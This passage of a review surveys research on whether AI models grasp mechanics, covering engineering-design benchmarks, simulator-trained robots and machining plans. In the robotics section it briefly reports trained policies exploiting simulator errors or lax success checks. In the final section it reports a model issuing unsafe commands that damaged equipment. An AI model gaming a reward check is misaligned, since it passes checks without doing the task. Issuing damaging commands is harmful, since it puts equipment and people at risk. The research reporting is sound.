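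Rewards that give partial credit aren't always harmful. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used them to train models, which learned to centre blocks almost exactly. The reward fell steeply with distance from the centre, and blocks could be displaced to either side, so no single answer would have scored well across the training pictures. Before training a model with partial credit, researchers can check how well it would score by giving the same answer every time.

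All of these experiments concern separate objects that fall, collide or rest on one another. None trained a model on gears or pulleys, whose parts constrain one another's motion. A model can judge many towers from the position of one block, but it must follow every connection in a gear train to predict how the train moves. Success with towers would therefore be weak evidence that a model can predict how machines move, and models already transfer poorly from one tower task to another.

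A program that rebuilds the scene can avoid part of the problem. In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that needs no extra training. It identifies the objects in a video, reconstructs their shapes, tracks their movements and fits equations of motion to them. To answer a question about what would happen if an object were removed, it edits the reconstructed scene and calculates the new motion. On such "what if" questions, it scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.5, the strongest of the other models they tested.

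The system outperformed the same vision-language model reasoning on its own by 38 points on CLEVRER, which contains simulated videos of simple colliding shapes, but by only 8 on Physion++, where it has to infer hidden properties such as mass from how things move. A program with a correct description of the scene can apply the laws of motion the same way to every question, which the trained models did not manage. Getting that description from a video is still difficult when the relevant quantities are not visible.

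## Whether models can design machines and set up engineering calculations

In the experiments so far, researchers supplied a scene and the model had to work something out about it. An engineer usually starts instead with a desired result, such as a shelf that stays up or a boulder that clears a wall, and has to find an arrangement of parts that produces it. The engineer then has to describe that arrangement precisely enough for a program to check it.

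### What engineering data adds to a textbook

Suppose the shelf bracket is a flat steel strip, 30 mm wide, bent into an L. The shelf's 200-newton load bends the strip at its corner with a torque of 30 newton-metres. The highest stress there is

$$\sigma = \frac{6M}{b\,t^2}$$

where $M$ is the torque, $b$ the width of the strip and $t$ its thickness. For a strip 3 mm thick this gives 667 megapascals (millions of newtons per square metre). Ordinary structural steel bends permanently at about 250, so the strip folds. At 6 mm the stress is 167, and the strip holds.

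A student solving a textbook problem would be given the thickness and calculate the stress. A design record might show that somebody tried 3 mm first, what happened to it, and why they chose 6 mm over a cheaper 5 mm. It would also show which load the designer had in mind. If a visitor leans on the front edge, 30 cm from the wall, with a force of 400 newtons, this adds 120 newton-metres to the bending moment, and the stress in the 6 mm strip rises to 833 megapascals. The formula is the same in both cases, but the designer has to think of the visitor, and the statics problems that Douglas and colleagues sorted almost never require that step.

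Much of this material never leaves the company that produced it. Drawings and test results would help competitors, contracts often keep customers' requirements confidential, and few firms gain anything by publishing their failures. Eremenko described this shortage for aircraft. People who write tests for AI models also run into restrictions. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, had graduate students and researchers write 101 design tasks, and checking the answers to 34 of those tasks requires licensed software such as MATLAB.

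### Training on designs

P-1 AI, Eremenko's company, wants to make up for the shortage by training models on imaginary designs, most of them close to proven ones. For the bracket, the training data might include thousands of strips between 4 and 8 mm thick and a few at 1 mm or 50 mm, each with its calculated stress and weight.

A model could learn from such a set that doubling the thickness doubles the weight and cuts the stress to a quarter. It couldn't learn anything about plasterboard unless somebody had included the wall in the calculation, and the set would contain no notes on why a designer changed their mind. P-1 AI does not seem to have published a measured result for a model trained this way, so for now the approach is supported only by argument.

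Published studies that train language models on real design records are few and narrow. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* describes one by Elhambakhsh, Grandi and Ko (2025), who fine-tuned models on the Oregon State Design Repository. The models learned to classify a component's function from its name and the name of its assembly, and did so much more accurately than general-purpose models. But the task involves no spatial information, so a model can learn that a part called "spring" stores energy without learning where the spring sits or which way it pulls.

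Other groups train AI models on 3D models of parts to turn a written description into a program that draws the part. Zhang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) that most of this work concerns shape and appearance and does not check whether the object would do its job. For calculations, the closest controlled study is still Hage and Buehler's, whose beam model learned a procedure that failed when the supports moved. Nobody seems to have trained a language model on a large set of stress calculations and then tested it on real parts.

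GeoPT (2026) trains a network on 3D shapes with simulated motion added, which prepares it to predict the physical behaviour of engineered objects. Because the network isn't a language model, the paper shows that such data is useful for specialised prediction, but not whether a chatbot would learn mechanics from it.

### From a written description to a simulation

Before a model can simulate a machine, it has to describe the machine to the simulator. The MecEng benchmark, built by researchers at the universities of Innsbruck and Augsburg, tests this step on 84 kinds of mechanical system. The model reads a description in words, picks the components it needs from a list, receives short instructions for those components and writes code for Exudyn, a program that simulates connected bodies. Another program then compares the result with an expert's version, checking which parts are connected and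 how, the values of masses, stiffnesses and other properties, and the paths along which the bodies move.

Fifty of the tasks involve rigid bodies, such as pendulums, slider-cranks, a Newton's cradle and a four-wheeled car. The others involve machine parts that bend, and for these the model must also construct each part's exact shape, divide it into small tetrahedra, set the material and mark the surfaces where other parts attach. Each model attempted 1,000 rigid systems and 240 flexible machines. The flexible machines needed 440 parts in total.

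| Model | Rigid systems | Flexible parts | Flexible machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.4% | 82.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | 80.2% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82.1% | 64.1% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.1% | 76.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Models score lower on flexible machines mostly because they shape the parts incorrectly. If a model gets each part right 82.7 percent of the time and a machine needs two, both will be right only about 68 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 produced all the necessary parts for 70.8 percent of the machines and assembled more than nine in ten of those correctly. The leading models struggled even with a mounting bracket because they bevelled the wrong edges.

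A simulation that runs but gives a wrong answer is more dangerous than one that crashes, because the user gets no warning. Averaged over the eight best open-weight models, 9.9 percent of the rigid systems failed to run, and another 17.1 percent ran but failed the comparison with the expert's version. The 17.1 percent somewhat overstates the danger, because some systems move correctly but fail the comparison when their values or connections differ from the expert's. About 12.6 percent ran but moved incorrectly. For Claude Opus 4.8, that figure is 3.6 percent.

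One such error occurs in a flexible task where the model has to stand a table on the ground. The table's reference point is the middle of its top, so if the legs are 70 cm long and the top is 4 cm thick, the reference point belongs at 72 cm. Many models put it at 70 cm, which sinks the feet 2 cm into the ground. The code still runs and the mistake is easy to miss in a printout, but someone who pictured the table would be unlikely to make it.

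Newer models do better, and the best open-weight models trail the commercial ones by roughly six to twelve months. Size predicts performance less reliably than release date. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters scored 62.5 percent on the rigid systems, while the 27-billion-parameter version scored 81.1. Longer reasoning raised Gemma 4 31B from 81.1 to 86.0 percent but lowered Qwen3.6-27B from 82.1 to 77.9. Across five models, longer reasoning cut errors in where parts attach and in mass and inertia by two-thirds to three-quarters, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain those mistakes.

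These scores probably understate what a model can do in ordinary use, since each model had only one attempt and could not run its code and correct it. The researchers also acknowledge that the best commercial model exposed about as many expert errors in the task descriptions and reference solutions as it made itself on the rigid systems.

But the descriptions already include much of the engineering. The one for the Newton's cradle gives the mass, radius and starting position of the balls, the length of each suspension and where it attaches to the ceiling. A similar description of the shelf would state the load, the thickness of the strip and that the screw holds. MecEng therefore tests whether a model can translate a finished design into a simulation, not whether it would have chosen a sensible design.

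### Designing for a purpose

EngDesign, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, requires models to produce designs. Each task gives goals and limits, the model proposes a solution, and a program tests it, often by simulation. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall pass rate, 34.4 percent. Most of the tasks concern circuits, computers, control systems and signals, and only seven concern mechanical systems. The best pass rate on those seven was 28.6 percent, or 6 successes in 21 attempts. On the 13 structural tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50 percent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

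Guo and colleagues labelled the failures of three models by hand. Missing domain knowledge and broken constraints made up more than half of the errors. Wrong arithmetic made up between 6 and 9 percent, so correcting it would have fixed few of the designs.

Two other benchmarks have models build machines in *Besiege*, a computer game in which players assemble blocks, wheels, hinges and motors and watch the result move under simulated physics. In one of them, *BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026), nine models built vehicles, bridges and rockets at three levels of difficulty, with 64 attempts at each. GPT-5 did much better than the others on most tasks.

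| Task | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | GPT-5 | 78.1% | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Vehicle | Best of the others | 25.0% | 4.7% | 15.6% |
| Bridge | GPT-5 | 85.9% | 59.4% | 10.9% |
| Bridge | Best of the others | 46.9% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Rocket | GPT-5 | 95.3% | 10.9% | 17.2% |
| Rocket | Best of the others | 31.2% | 31.2% | 3.1% |

The easy rocket task requires only an engine that produces more thrust than its own weight, while the other rocket tasks require an aircraft that takes off and reaches a set height. This difference explains much of GPT-5's fall from 95.3 to 10.9 percent. The hard bridge is longer, and models are allowed to build it from up to three sections, which have to fit together.

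The most common mistakes during construction were placing a part where another part already was and attaching one to a face that was already in use. Both are failures to keep track of what has already been built. Zhang and colleagues tested this ability directly by giving models the instructions for faulty machines and asking which blocks overlapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41.6 percent of the overlapping pairs, o3 found 14.3 percent, and Claude Opus 4 found 3.9 percent.

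Some of the bridges used trusses (frameworks of triangles), although nothing in the instructions showed how to build one. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that what models learn about structures from text includes spatial information. That supports the view that ordinary text already teaches some mechanics, though a model may also reproduce a truss because bridges usually have them, without knowing which members carry the load. Showing the models a very strong example bridge did not help. GPT-5's success rate on the easy bridge fell from 85.9 to 65.6 percent, perhaps because it tried to copy the example and made mistakes.

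Zhang and colleagues' BesiegeField test covers more kinds of machine. In its gear task, the model has to place cogs that carry rotation from a powered cog to a distant one. Each cog must mesh with the next without overlapping it, so two cogs of radius 1 need centres 2 apart. Models from the same year differed widely on this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts, o3 in 38, Claude Opus 4 in 4 and Qwen3-Coder in none. Random placement succeeded in 5.

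For catapults and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues compared the models with a program that assembles random valid machines, edits them at random and keeps whatever scores best. After the same three stages of building and revision, Gemini's catapults averaged 15.7 points and the random program's averaged 0.9. For vehicles, the averages were 30.0 and 10.4, so blind search alone clearly doesn't explain Gemini's scores.

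General programming skill is not enough, though. OpenAI's coding agent Codex built better vehicles than Gemini, with an average of 48.0, but its catapults averaged only 5.9 even when it could look at images of them. A vehicle mainly has to be stable and have its wheels the right way round, whereas a catapult needs several parts to act on one another in the right order within a fraction of a second.

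Zhang and colleagues also had 57 people try one task each, after a ten-minute video and twenty minutes of practice. The people did better than the models on catapults, and the averages were similar for carrying a stone across rough ground. The people switched more readily between making small repairs and starting again, while the models tended to keep patching their first idea.

### A catapult that threw backwards

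Zhang and colleagues print the successive steps of one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed designs. Gemini was told to design a machine that would throw a boulder in an arc, as far, high and fast as possible. It planned a wide base, a tower, a motor at the top, a log as the throwing arm, and a container at the end of the log to hold the boulder. The plan was sensible, and Gemini chose the right parts for the right reasons.

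The tower it built was a single column of wooden blocks. Gemini's review of the design, before any simulation, included a warning that the column was far too weak. A later version had a counterweight and two elastic bands but still stood on one column.

In the simulation, the top block of the tower broke within the first 0.4 seconds. The boulder flew off in the wrong direction at about 19 units of length per second, and it was still behind its starting point when the five-second record ended. It never rose more than about 0.3 units above where it began.

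Gemini's explanation was that the motor, the counterweight and the bands had together overloaded the tower, which is plausible for the broken block. It removed the counterweight and the bands, kept the column, and predicted that the arm would now "swing upwards smoothly".

The recorded positions show that it could not. The boulder started 4.5 units directly above the motor, so the arm already pointed straight up. From there an arm can only swing down, and it throws its load level or downwards. The arm also could not have swung underneath and come up from behind, because it was longer than the motor's height above the ground and would have hit the ground. A real catapult starts with its arm lowered so that it can throw its load upwards.

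The machine therefore failed because the tower could not bear the forces and because the arm started in the wrong position and swung the wrong way. The arm's geometry is the more basic fault, since a machine with a stronger tower would probably have thrown the boulder backwards too. Bad timing was not a cause. Every machine in the test settles under gravity before its motors switch on according to the same fixed schedule, so a designer only has to mount the motor to suit that schedule. Gemini's repair corrected neither the arm's position nor its direction, and the paper shows no result for the repaired machine.

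Other failures were purely geometric. One of Gemini's catapults did not throw the boulder because the container was slightly out of place, and it worked once the researchers moved the container by hand. When they gave Gemini's written plans to other models, those models built things that looked more like catapults but still had most of the same difficulty placing the parts.

### Training on simulator scores

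If a simulator can score a machine, the score can also serve as a reward. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-14B. They first fine-tuned it on 9,982 machines by Gemini, each with the reasoning behind it, and then trained it by reinforcement learning for 400 steps. The reward was

$$R = V \times P$$

where $V$ is 1 for a valid machine and 0 for an invalid one, and $P$ measures performance. For vehicles, $P$ is the distance travelled. For catapults, it is the boulder's greatest height times its greatest distance, and a catapult earns nothing unless the boulder rises above 3 metres, so that merely rolling it forward does not pay. Afterwards, each version of the model designed 50 machines per task.

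| Training | Valid catapults | Average score | Best score | Valid vehicles | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.06 | 2.41 | 46 | 4.97 | 19.10 |
| Examples only | 9 | 0.11 | 5.54 | 40 | 4.67 | 20.23 |
| Simulator scores only | 12 | 0.13 | 5.92 | 41 | 3.72 | 24.08 |
| Both | 11 | 0.14 | 7.14 | 42 | 5.05 | 45.72 |

Training improved the best machine a great deal but barely raised the average. The fully trained model's 50 catapults averaged 0.14, for a total of about 7, and the best one alone scored 7.14, so only that one threw the boulder any real distance. Without each model's best vehicle, the vehicle average would be about 4.2 for the fully trained model, slightly less than for the untrained one.

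Zhang and colleagues argue that the best score is what counts in design, because an engineer can generate fifty machines, simulate them all and build only the best one. That is fair where simulation is reliable and takes little compute. But one success in 50 is very weak evidence that the model understands catapults better. The best score also rose during training, so the improvement is probably not just luck at the end, but a model that understood why catapults work should produce more than one working design.

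The researchers similarly report that training adjusted positions, supports and orientations within a design the model already favoured, and rarely led to a different mechanism. The designs became less varied as the rewards rose.

They also tested each trained model on the other task. The model trained on catapults produced a vehicle that scored 43.70, more than twice the best score from the examples alone, though only 28 of its 50 vehicles were valid. This hints at transfer between quite different machines, whereas Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found no transfer between tasks on the same block towers. But the catapult-trained model's average vehicle score of 4.57 was no higher than the untrained model's, so the hint again depends on a few high-scoring machines.

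Training on Prabhudesai and colleagues' simulated problems improved their models more clearly than training on catapult design improved Qwen. The reward may explain part of the difference, because nearly all of Qwen's catapults scored zero, which gave the training algorithm little to reinforce.

### How far a model can rely on a simulator

The case for letting a model call a simulator depends on the model being able to set one up. Given a complete specification of the machine, the leading models tested in 2026 set up simulations well for rigid bodies and adequately for parts that bend, and newer models will probably do better. Results also depend on the format in which the model describes the machine. In BesiegeField, models describe a machine by saying which block attaches to which face of another. When they had to give every block's coordinates instead, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Scout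 produced no readable machine in eight attempts each. Prabhudesai and colleagues' agent also did better with ready-made parts than with MuJoCo's own format.

A simulator helps most when the model can use the results to revise its design. Gemini's first catapults averaged 8.5 points. The average was 8.2 after the model criticised and revised them without running them, and 15.7 after it had seen simulations. In a follow-up test in BuildArena, every easy bridge that had failed succeeded within five rounds of simulator feedback. On 71 of the EngDesign tasks, o3 reached almost 60 percent after ten rounds of revision. Models evidently can't reliably predict how these machines will behave, but they don't need to if they can run a simulation.

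In EngDesign, though, the feedback came from the program that graded the answers, and an expert had already written every design requirement into it. A designer with a new problem has no such program. Someone first has to decide which loads to apply, which parts may bend and what counts as failure. If a model leaves something out, its design can pass every check without meeting the real requirements.

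Models also need some knowledge of mechanics to use feedback, because more information about a failure helps only if they can tell which part of it matters. Gemini received the boulder's position every fifth of a second and still recommended a lighter arm for a catapult that was throwing the wrong way. Detailed feedback helped Gemini more than a score alone (an average of 15.7 against 9.7), but o3 did better with the score alone (7.1 against 5.3).

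So a model that calls a simulator still needs some mechanical understanding, such as that a table's feet belong on the floor, a catapult's arm starts low, and people lean on shelves. None of these tests shows whether a model asked to check the steel strip would include the visitor's load without being prompted.

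## Where simulators and the physical world differ: machining and robots

Simulators leave out details, such as the crumbling plaster behind the shelf bracket. Some jobs tolerate these omissions, but others don't. A machinist may have to scrap a part that bent by a few tenths of a millimetre, and dust on a block may make a robot drop it.

### What simulators simplify

Roboticists call the difference between simulation and the real world the reality gap. Much of it comes from contact, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025). Real materials deform where they touch, friction changes with speed, and surfaces can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To save computing time, simulators replace all this with a few contact points, a simple friction rule or a set of springs. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) also lists rolling resistance and the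 squashing of soft materials among the effects that most simulators sacrifice for speed.

Most robot simulators also treat solid parts as perfectly rigid. A real robot arm bends and vibrates under load, and its gears have backlash, a little free play between the teeth. Wear and heat change these properties over time, and simulators usually ignore both. Even if a simulator's equations are right, a user may enter the wrong mass or friction because some of these values are hard to measure.

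A model can learn such a simplification as if it were a fact about the world. Suppose a gripper holds a block of mass $m$ between two fingers, each pressing with force $N$. If the friction coefficient is $\mu$, the block stays up when

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

A 0.5 kg block weighs 4.9 newtons, so if the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.5, each finger of a two-fingered gripper must press with at least 4.9 newtons to hold it. A model trained only at that friction and rewarded for gripping gently will settle at about 5 newtons per finger. If the real block is dusty and $\mu$ is 0.3, each finger must press with 8.2 newtons, and the robot drops the block. Because friction never changed in training, the model could succeed there without learning how the required grip depends on friction.

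Aljalbout and colleagues warn that training can also reward a policy (the trained rule that chooses a robot's actions) for exploiting errors in the simulator. *Physical AI* (2026) lists a related fault, in which the simulator counts an attempt as successful when it would fail in reality. For example, a check that only tests whether a peg's tip is below the rim of a hole will count a peg jammed halfway as inserted.

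### Varying the simulator during training

The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which the program draws new values for friction, mass, lighting and delays in each training run, in the hope that the real values fall within the ranges it samples. If the gripper's coefficient of friction varies between 0.2 and 0.8, a grip that holds in every run needs 4.9 / (2 × 0.2), or about 12 newtons. That is enough for the dusty block, but it would crush a paper cup that buckles at 10 newtons.

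A robot that can sense slipping can do better by starting with a gentle grip and tightening it when the block moves. Training with many different frictions rewards this behavior. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that go further by training a network to infer hidden properties of the surroundings so the policy can adjust to them.

With these methods, policies trained in simulation have walked four-legged robots over rough ground and beaten human champions at drone racing. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of real physics is neither achievable nor necessary for transfer. They cite work in which simulator settings chosen for good control outperformed the most likely physical values. This makes it harder to tell what a model has learned, since a policy may work in the real world because it tolerates wrong physics, without having learned the right physics.

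Randomization also varies only what the simulator represents. If a block is modeled as rigid, no choice of $\mu$ will make it compress like a sponge. It is hard to say how often this is the real obstacle because, as the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes, most writing on the gap assigns causes without measuring them. One paper it examines says randomization alone can't close the gap, but reports no experiment that isolates the problem. Another lists four possible reasons why a robot hand did worse in reality, including a faulty thumb, but tests none of them. A more direct check is to send identical commands to the simulator and the robot and compare how they move.

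### A thin brass part

A machining plan can look sensible and still ruin the part. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, while a milling machine moves a spinning cutter over a piece held still.

In April 2025, Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also machined prototype rocket engine parts, published *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*. Karvonen had asked several models for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on these two machines. The part is long and thin, with threads, several holes and two flat areas cut into its round surface. Most machinists in a prototype shop would consider it routine.

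Models from Anthropic and OpenAI failed at the visual step that comes before physical reasoning. They missed the flats and holes, or described holes that weren't there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, so Karvonen could judge its physical reasoning separately from its vision.

Gemini's clearest error was in how to hold the part. It usually proposed clamping one end in a collet block (a fixture that grips round bars), cutting some features, and then turning the whole block to drill a hole near the clamped end. But the block covers the spot for the hole however the machinist turns it.

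Gemini also ignored bending. If a tool pushes sideways with force $F$ on the free end of a round rod of length $L$ and diameter $d$, the end moves by

$$\delta = \frac{64\,F L^3}{3\pi E d^4}$$

where $E$ is the stiffness of the material, about 100 gigapascals for brass. Karvonen's part is 3/16 inch across, or 4.8 mm. If 50 mm of it sticks out and the tool pushes with 20 newtons, the end moves about 0.3 mm away from the tool and comes out too thick. The rod may also chatter, meaning that it vibrates rapidly against the tool and spoils the surface.

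For a soft brass rod this thin, Karvonen would start with a bar 3/4 inch thick and cut to the final diameter in one deep pass. The uncut metal between the tool and the clamp is then four times as thick and 256 times as stiff, because stiffness grows with the fourth power of diameter. Even if the deep cut pushed ten times as hard, the bar would move only about 0.01 mm. Textbooks advise taking several light cuts or supporting the free end with a tailstock, a centre that presses against it. Gemini suggested the tailstock when Karvonen asked about chatter, but the pressure can make a rod like this bow.

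The formula is in any textbook on the strength of materials, but Gemini's plans missed the need for it on this part. Recognizing that need is closer to engineering judgement than to textbook skill.

Karvonen blames missing data. Programmers leave behind code and a history of changes, but machinists learn from mentors and their own mistakes, and writing down everything they learn would take too long. Trial and error is a poor substitute when a mistake can cost thousands of dollars and a defect may take years to appear. Simulation could supply data, and Karvonen accepts that existing software can simulate most cutting operations accurately, though many other manufacturing processes have no good simulation.

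Training on such software could correct some of a model's errors but not others. A program that tracks the shapes of the tool, the part and the clamp would reject the collet block plan every time, so training on its results might well correct that mistake. If the same program treats the rod as rigid, it will accept the series of light cuts, and a model rewarded for accepted plans will learn to recommend such cuts. Randomizing the rod's dimensions would not help unless the program also simulated bending.

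Karvonen's test covers one part, and one expert judged the plans without numerical scores. It is good evidence that these mistakes happen, but weaker evidence of how common they are across machining.

### Later machining plans

Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the company Amodo, reports a more systematic test in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, received engineering drawings of two parts and had to list the lathe operations in order, with tools and positions. A program then ran 30 to 50 checks on each plan.

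The models mostly put operations in the right order, made rough cuts before finishing cuts, and usually aimed for the middle of the permitted range of sizes. Andy tried to trick them with a metal bar that was large enough to contain the part but left only 5 mm for holding it and cutting it off. Every model avoided that bar every time. Some plans allowed for the way a thread expands as the tool cuts it, though most missed this.

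No model produced a fully correct plan for the harder part. Some confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one. Others left the free end unsupported, although they had used the support correctly elsewhere. Asking the models to review their own plans didn't raise their scores.

One mistake is often enough to scrap a part, so a plan that passes most of the checks can still be useless. If a model passed each of 40 independent checks 98 percent of the time, only about 45 percent of its plans would pass them all. Omitting a step the model has evidently learned is a different problem from not having learned why the step matters, and practice with an automatic checker may be enough to fix the omissions.

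Drawings with every dimension marked are easier to read than pictures of a finished part, which may explain why these results look better than Karvonen's. Karvonen has since tried newer models on the brass part, up to Claude Fable 5, and reports some progress in recognising features but little or none in spatial or mechanical reasoning. DeepSeek's V4 preview recognised the part's features better than Claude did, but then proposed standing the part upright to drill a hole that should go through its side, which would put the hole along its length instead.

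Andy suspects that machine shops already have the training data on old hard drives, as drawings stored with the instructions their machines followed. These files would be real engineering data, and they would reflect bending and chatter indirectly, because the shops used settings that worked. They would rarely include the machinist's reasons for choosing those settings or a record of what went wrong before.

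### Driving the motors or directing the robot

With robots, researchers can test whether a model knows what to do separately from whether it can produce the right forces and movements. Anthropic's researchers did this in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) by giving language models several ways to control the same machines. A model could set the motor torques itself, write a program to set them, train a separate controller, or direct a controller that already worked.

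The models were weakest when they had to handle the forces. No model ever got a simulated humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. Several kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, but the researchers paused the simulation while each model decided on its next command. The models produced less than one command per second, while controlling the legs in real time would take about 83.

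Models controlled a simulated arm on a fixed base, choosing the gripper's movements but not the motor torques. They completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Newer models reached and grasped objects more often but failed later in the task.

Much of this failure came from trouble locating objects and had little to do with mechanics. Berman and colleagues gave the models a movable cursor that reported which object was under it and how far away that object was. On ten tasks, this raised the success rate of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in the study, from 6 to 32 percent, although the cursor gave no information about weight or friction.

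Success rates rose much further when a vision-language-action model proposed each action and the language model could accept or change it. A vision-language-action model is a network trained to turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. On familiar tasks, the pair still did worse than the network alone because the language models overrode good suggestions. On three new tasks that the network always failed, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded. A language model's planning can therefore help even when it controls movement poorly.

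### Planning with the movements taken care of

*BuilderBench* (2025) comes closer to testing planning alone. It is a set of block-building tasks in MuJoCo, designed for agents that learn from their own experience. The agent receives the position of every cube as numbers and can call a ready-made action that picks up a cube and places it, so neither perception nor motor control explains most of its failures.

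In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach report results for models available in March 2026. Agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash could solve some easier tasks with up to nine cubes but failed the hard ones. Each agent had several attempts and could write itself notes between them.

One hard task is to balance two 4 cm cubes side by side on a single cube, making a T. Each upper cube's centre is 2 cm from the middle of the lower cube, exactly above its edge, so the slightest nudge tips it off. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified this overlap as marginal but wrongly guessed that the two upper cubes would steady each other. They can't, because they tip away from each other.

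The solution is to turn the bottom cube by 45 degrees. Its corners then reach

$$\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 2.8 \text{ cm}$$

from the middle, so the centres of both upper cubes lie over solid support. The calculation takes one line, and the agent had all the numbers it needed. It never considered turning the cube.

Another task requires two cubes to end up stacked in mid-air, which the agent can do by gripping both at once. Claude instead assumed there was an invisible base under the target, although cubes had already come to rest on the ground at that spot. Ghugare and colleagues think the main weakness is exploration, since the agents kept trying whatever seemed likely to finish the task immediately and rarely ran an experiment to learn something. That explanation fits the mid-air task, but the failure on the T was at least as much a failure to search for a better arrangement, which the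 agent could have done without touching a block.

### A model trained only in simulation

The strongest evidence that simulator training can carry over to real objects comes from Tang, Zhang and colleagues' *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026), in which they trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning. In each round, the model receives camera images, reasons in words and gives the gripper's next position and angle. Ordinary control software then calculates the joint angles and moves the arm. The reward is 1 if the simulator registers the task as complete and 0 otherwise.

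The model's robot training used no data from real robots. It first trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a one-armed robot, which Berman and colleagues had adapted for their own tasks. It then trained on two tasks from another benchmark, RoboDojo, using a simulated robot with two arms. In one task it picks up a named object, and in the other it pushes three blocks into line with a set square. The real trials used the same two tasks on a third robot, which the model had never controlled.

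| Model | Picking up an object | Aligning blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Trained on LIBERO only | 6 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 30 |
| Final model | 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 18 of 30 |

With 30 trials, the final model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 percent, but the improvement is far too large to be luck. The model was already familiar with the two tasks, but the robot, the camera images and the physical contact were new to it. The version trained only on LIBERO succeeded less often but is better evidence of broad transfer, because it had not practised the tasks or used two arms.

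This is a much better result than tower-judging models achieved on photographs. One likely reason is that the robot model gets a new image after every move. If it reaches 2 cm too far to the left, it can use the next image to correct the error, whereas a model that judges a photograph answers only once.

Transfer to other tasks was much weaker. On the full simulated RoboDojo benchmark, the final model succeeded in 21 of 540 attempts, and 15 of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised. Before training, the model succeeded once. The final model filled its context window in 370 of the attempts, so the low score partly reflects how long the tasks are.

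The model appears to have learned mostly how to use the robot's controls. Before training, it ran out of its 25 permitted rounds in 25 of the 30 real trials, which suggests slow and inaccurate steering more than a false belief about forces. The model never chooses how hard the motors push, and the prompt explains the coordinates and how to point the gripper downwards. After training, its score on ERQA, a set of questions about physical situations, fell from 68.5 to 66.5 percent, a change small enough to be chance. If training had greatly improved its general understanding of the physical world, that score would probably have risen.

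The skill does go beyond repeating a memorised movement, though. Tang and colleagues gave the LIBERO-trained reasoning model instructions for different tasks in familiar scenes, and it succeeded 57.4 percent of the time. A vision-language-action model that had learned from demonstrations succeeded only 0.75 percent of the time, because it tended to repeat the task it had been trained on. The reasoning model could interpret the new instructions and steer the arm to follow them, but this is mainly evidence of understanding language and space.

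The objects that defeated it may say more about mechanics. All three versions knocked over an air pump in every trial. When something pushes a free-standing object sideways, it tips instead of sliding if the push is higher than

$$h = \frac{b}{2\mu}$$

where $b$ is the width of its base and $\mu$ its friction with the table. With a base of 6 cm and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the limit is 7.5 cm. A model that took this into account would approach a tall object low down, or from directly above. Whether the models misjudged the risk or just missed their grip is unclear, and six trials with one object can't settle it.

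### Faults that only the real robot has

Leading commercial models can also control robot arms without special training by the researchers testing them. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5 percent of attempts on RoboDojo in simulation, more than any of 40 published robot policies. It did best when the hard part was understanding the request. It arranged blocks to make the largest number in 60 percent of attempts but built a tower in only 2 percent, while the best specialised policy built one in 78.7 percent. In one attempt, GPT-6 Astra knocked the tower down while reaching for the next block.

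The researchers stopped the tests on real hardware because Astra gave so many unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. They caution that such failures don't show whether the cause is missing physical knowledge, poor visual perception or awkward controls.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on real arms, with limits on how far an arm could move at once. Each of nine models made 20 attempts at each of six tasks, with partial credit for partial progress. The best models averaged between 45 and 48 percent. Record scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, but that pace can't last long because scores can't exceed 100 percent.

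The real arms sagged under their own weight, and the cameras' viewpoints made positions hard to judge. Every model had trouble with this, but the stronger ones detected the errors and compensated for them. In one task, the models had to stack bowls that were too wide for the gripper to hold except by the thin rim. The gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether it held a rim or nothing. The five stronger models lifted the bowl slightly to check whether they had gripped it, and they finished the task in at least 70 percent of attempts. The four weaker ones often let go of bowls they were holding, and none finished the task in more than 25 percent of attempts.

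A model that tests its grip in this way can work with a rough estimate of friction and an arm that is always slightly off target. The method requires that failed attempts do little harm, as when a robot can pick up a bowl again. By the time a machinist notices chatter during the final cut, it has already spoiled the part.

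## How to test for mechanical understanding

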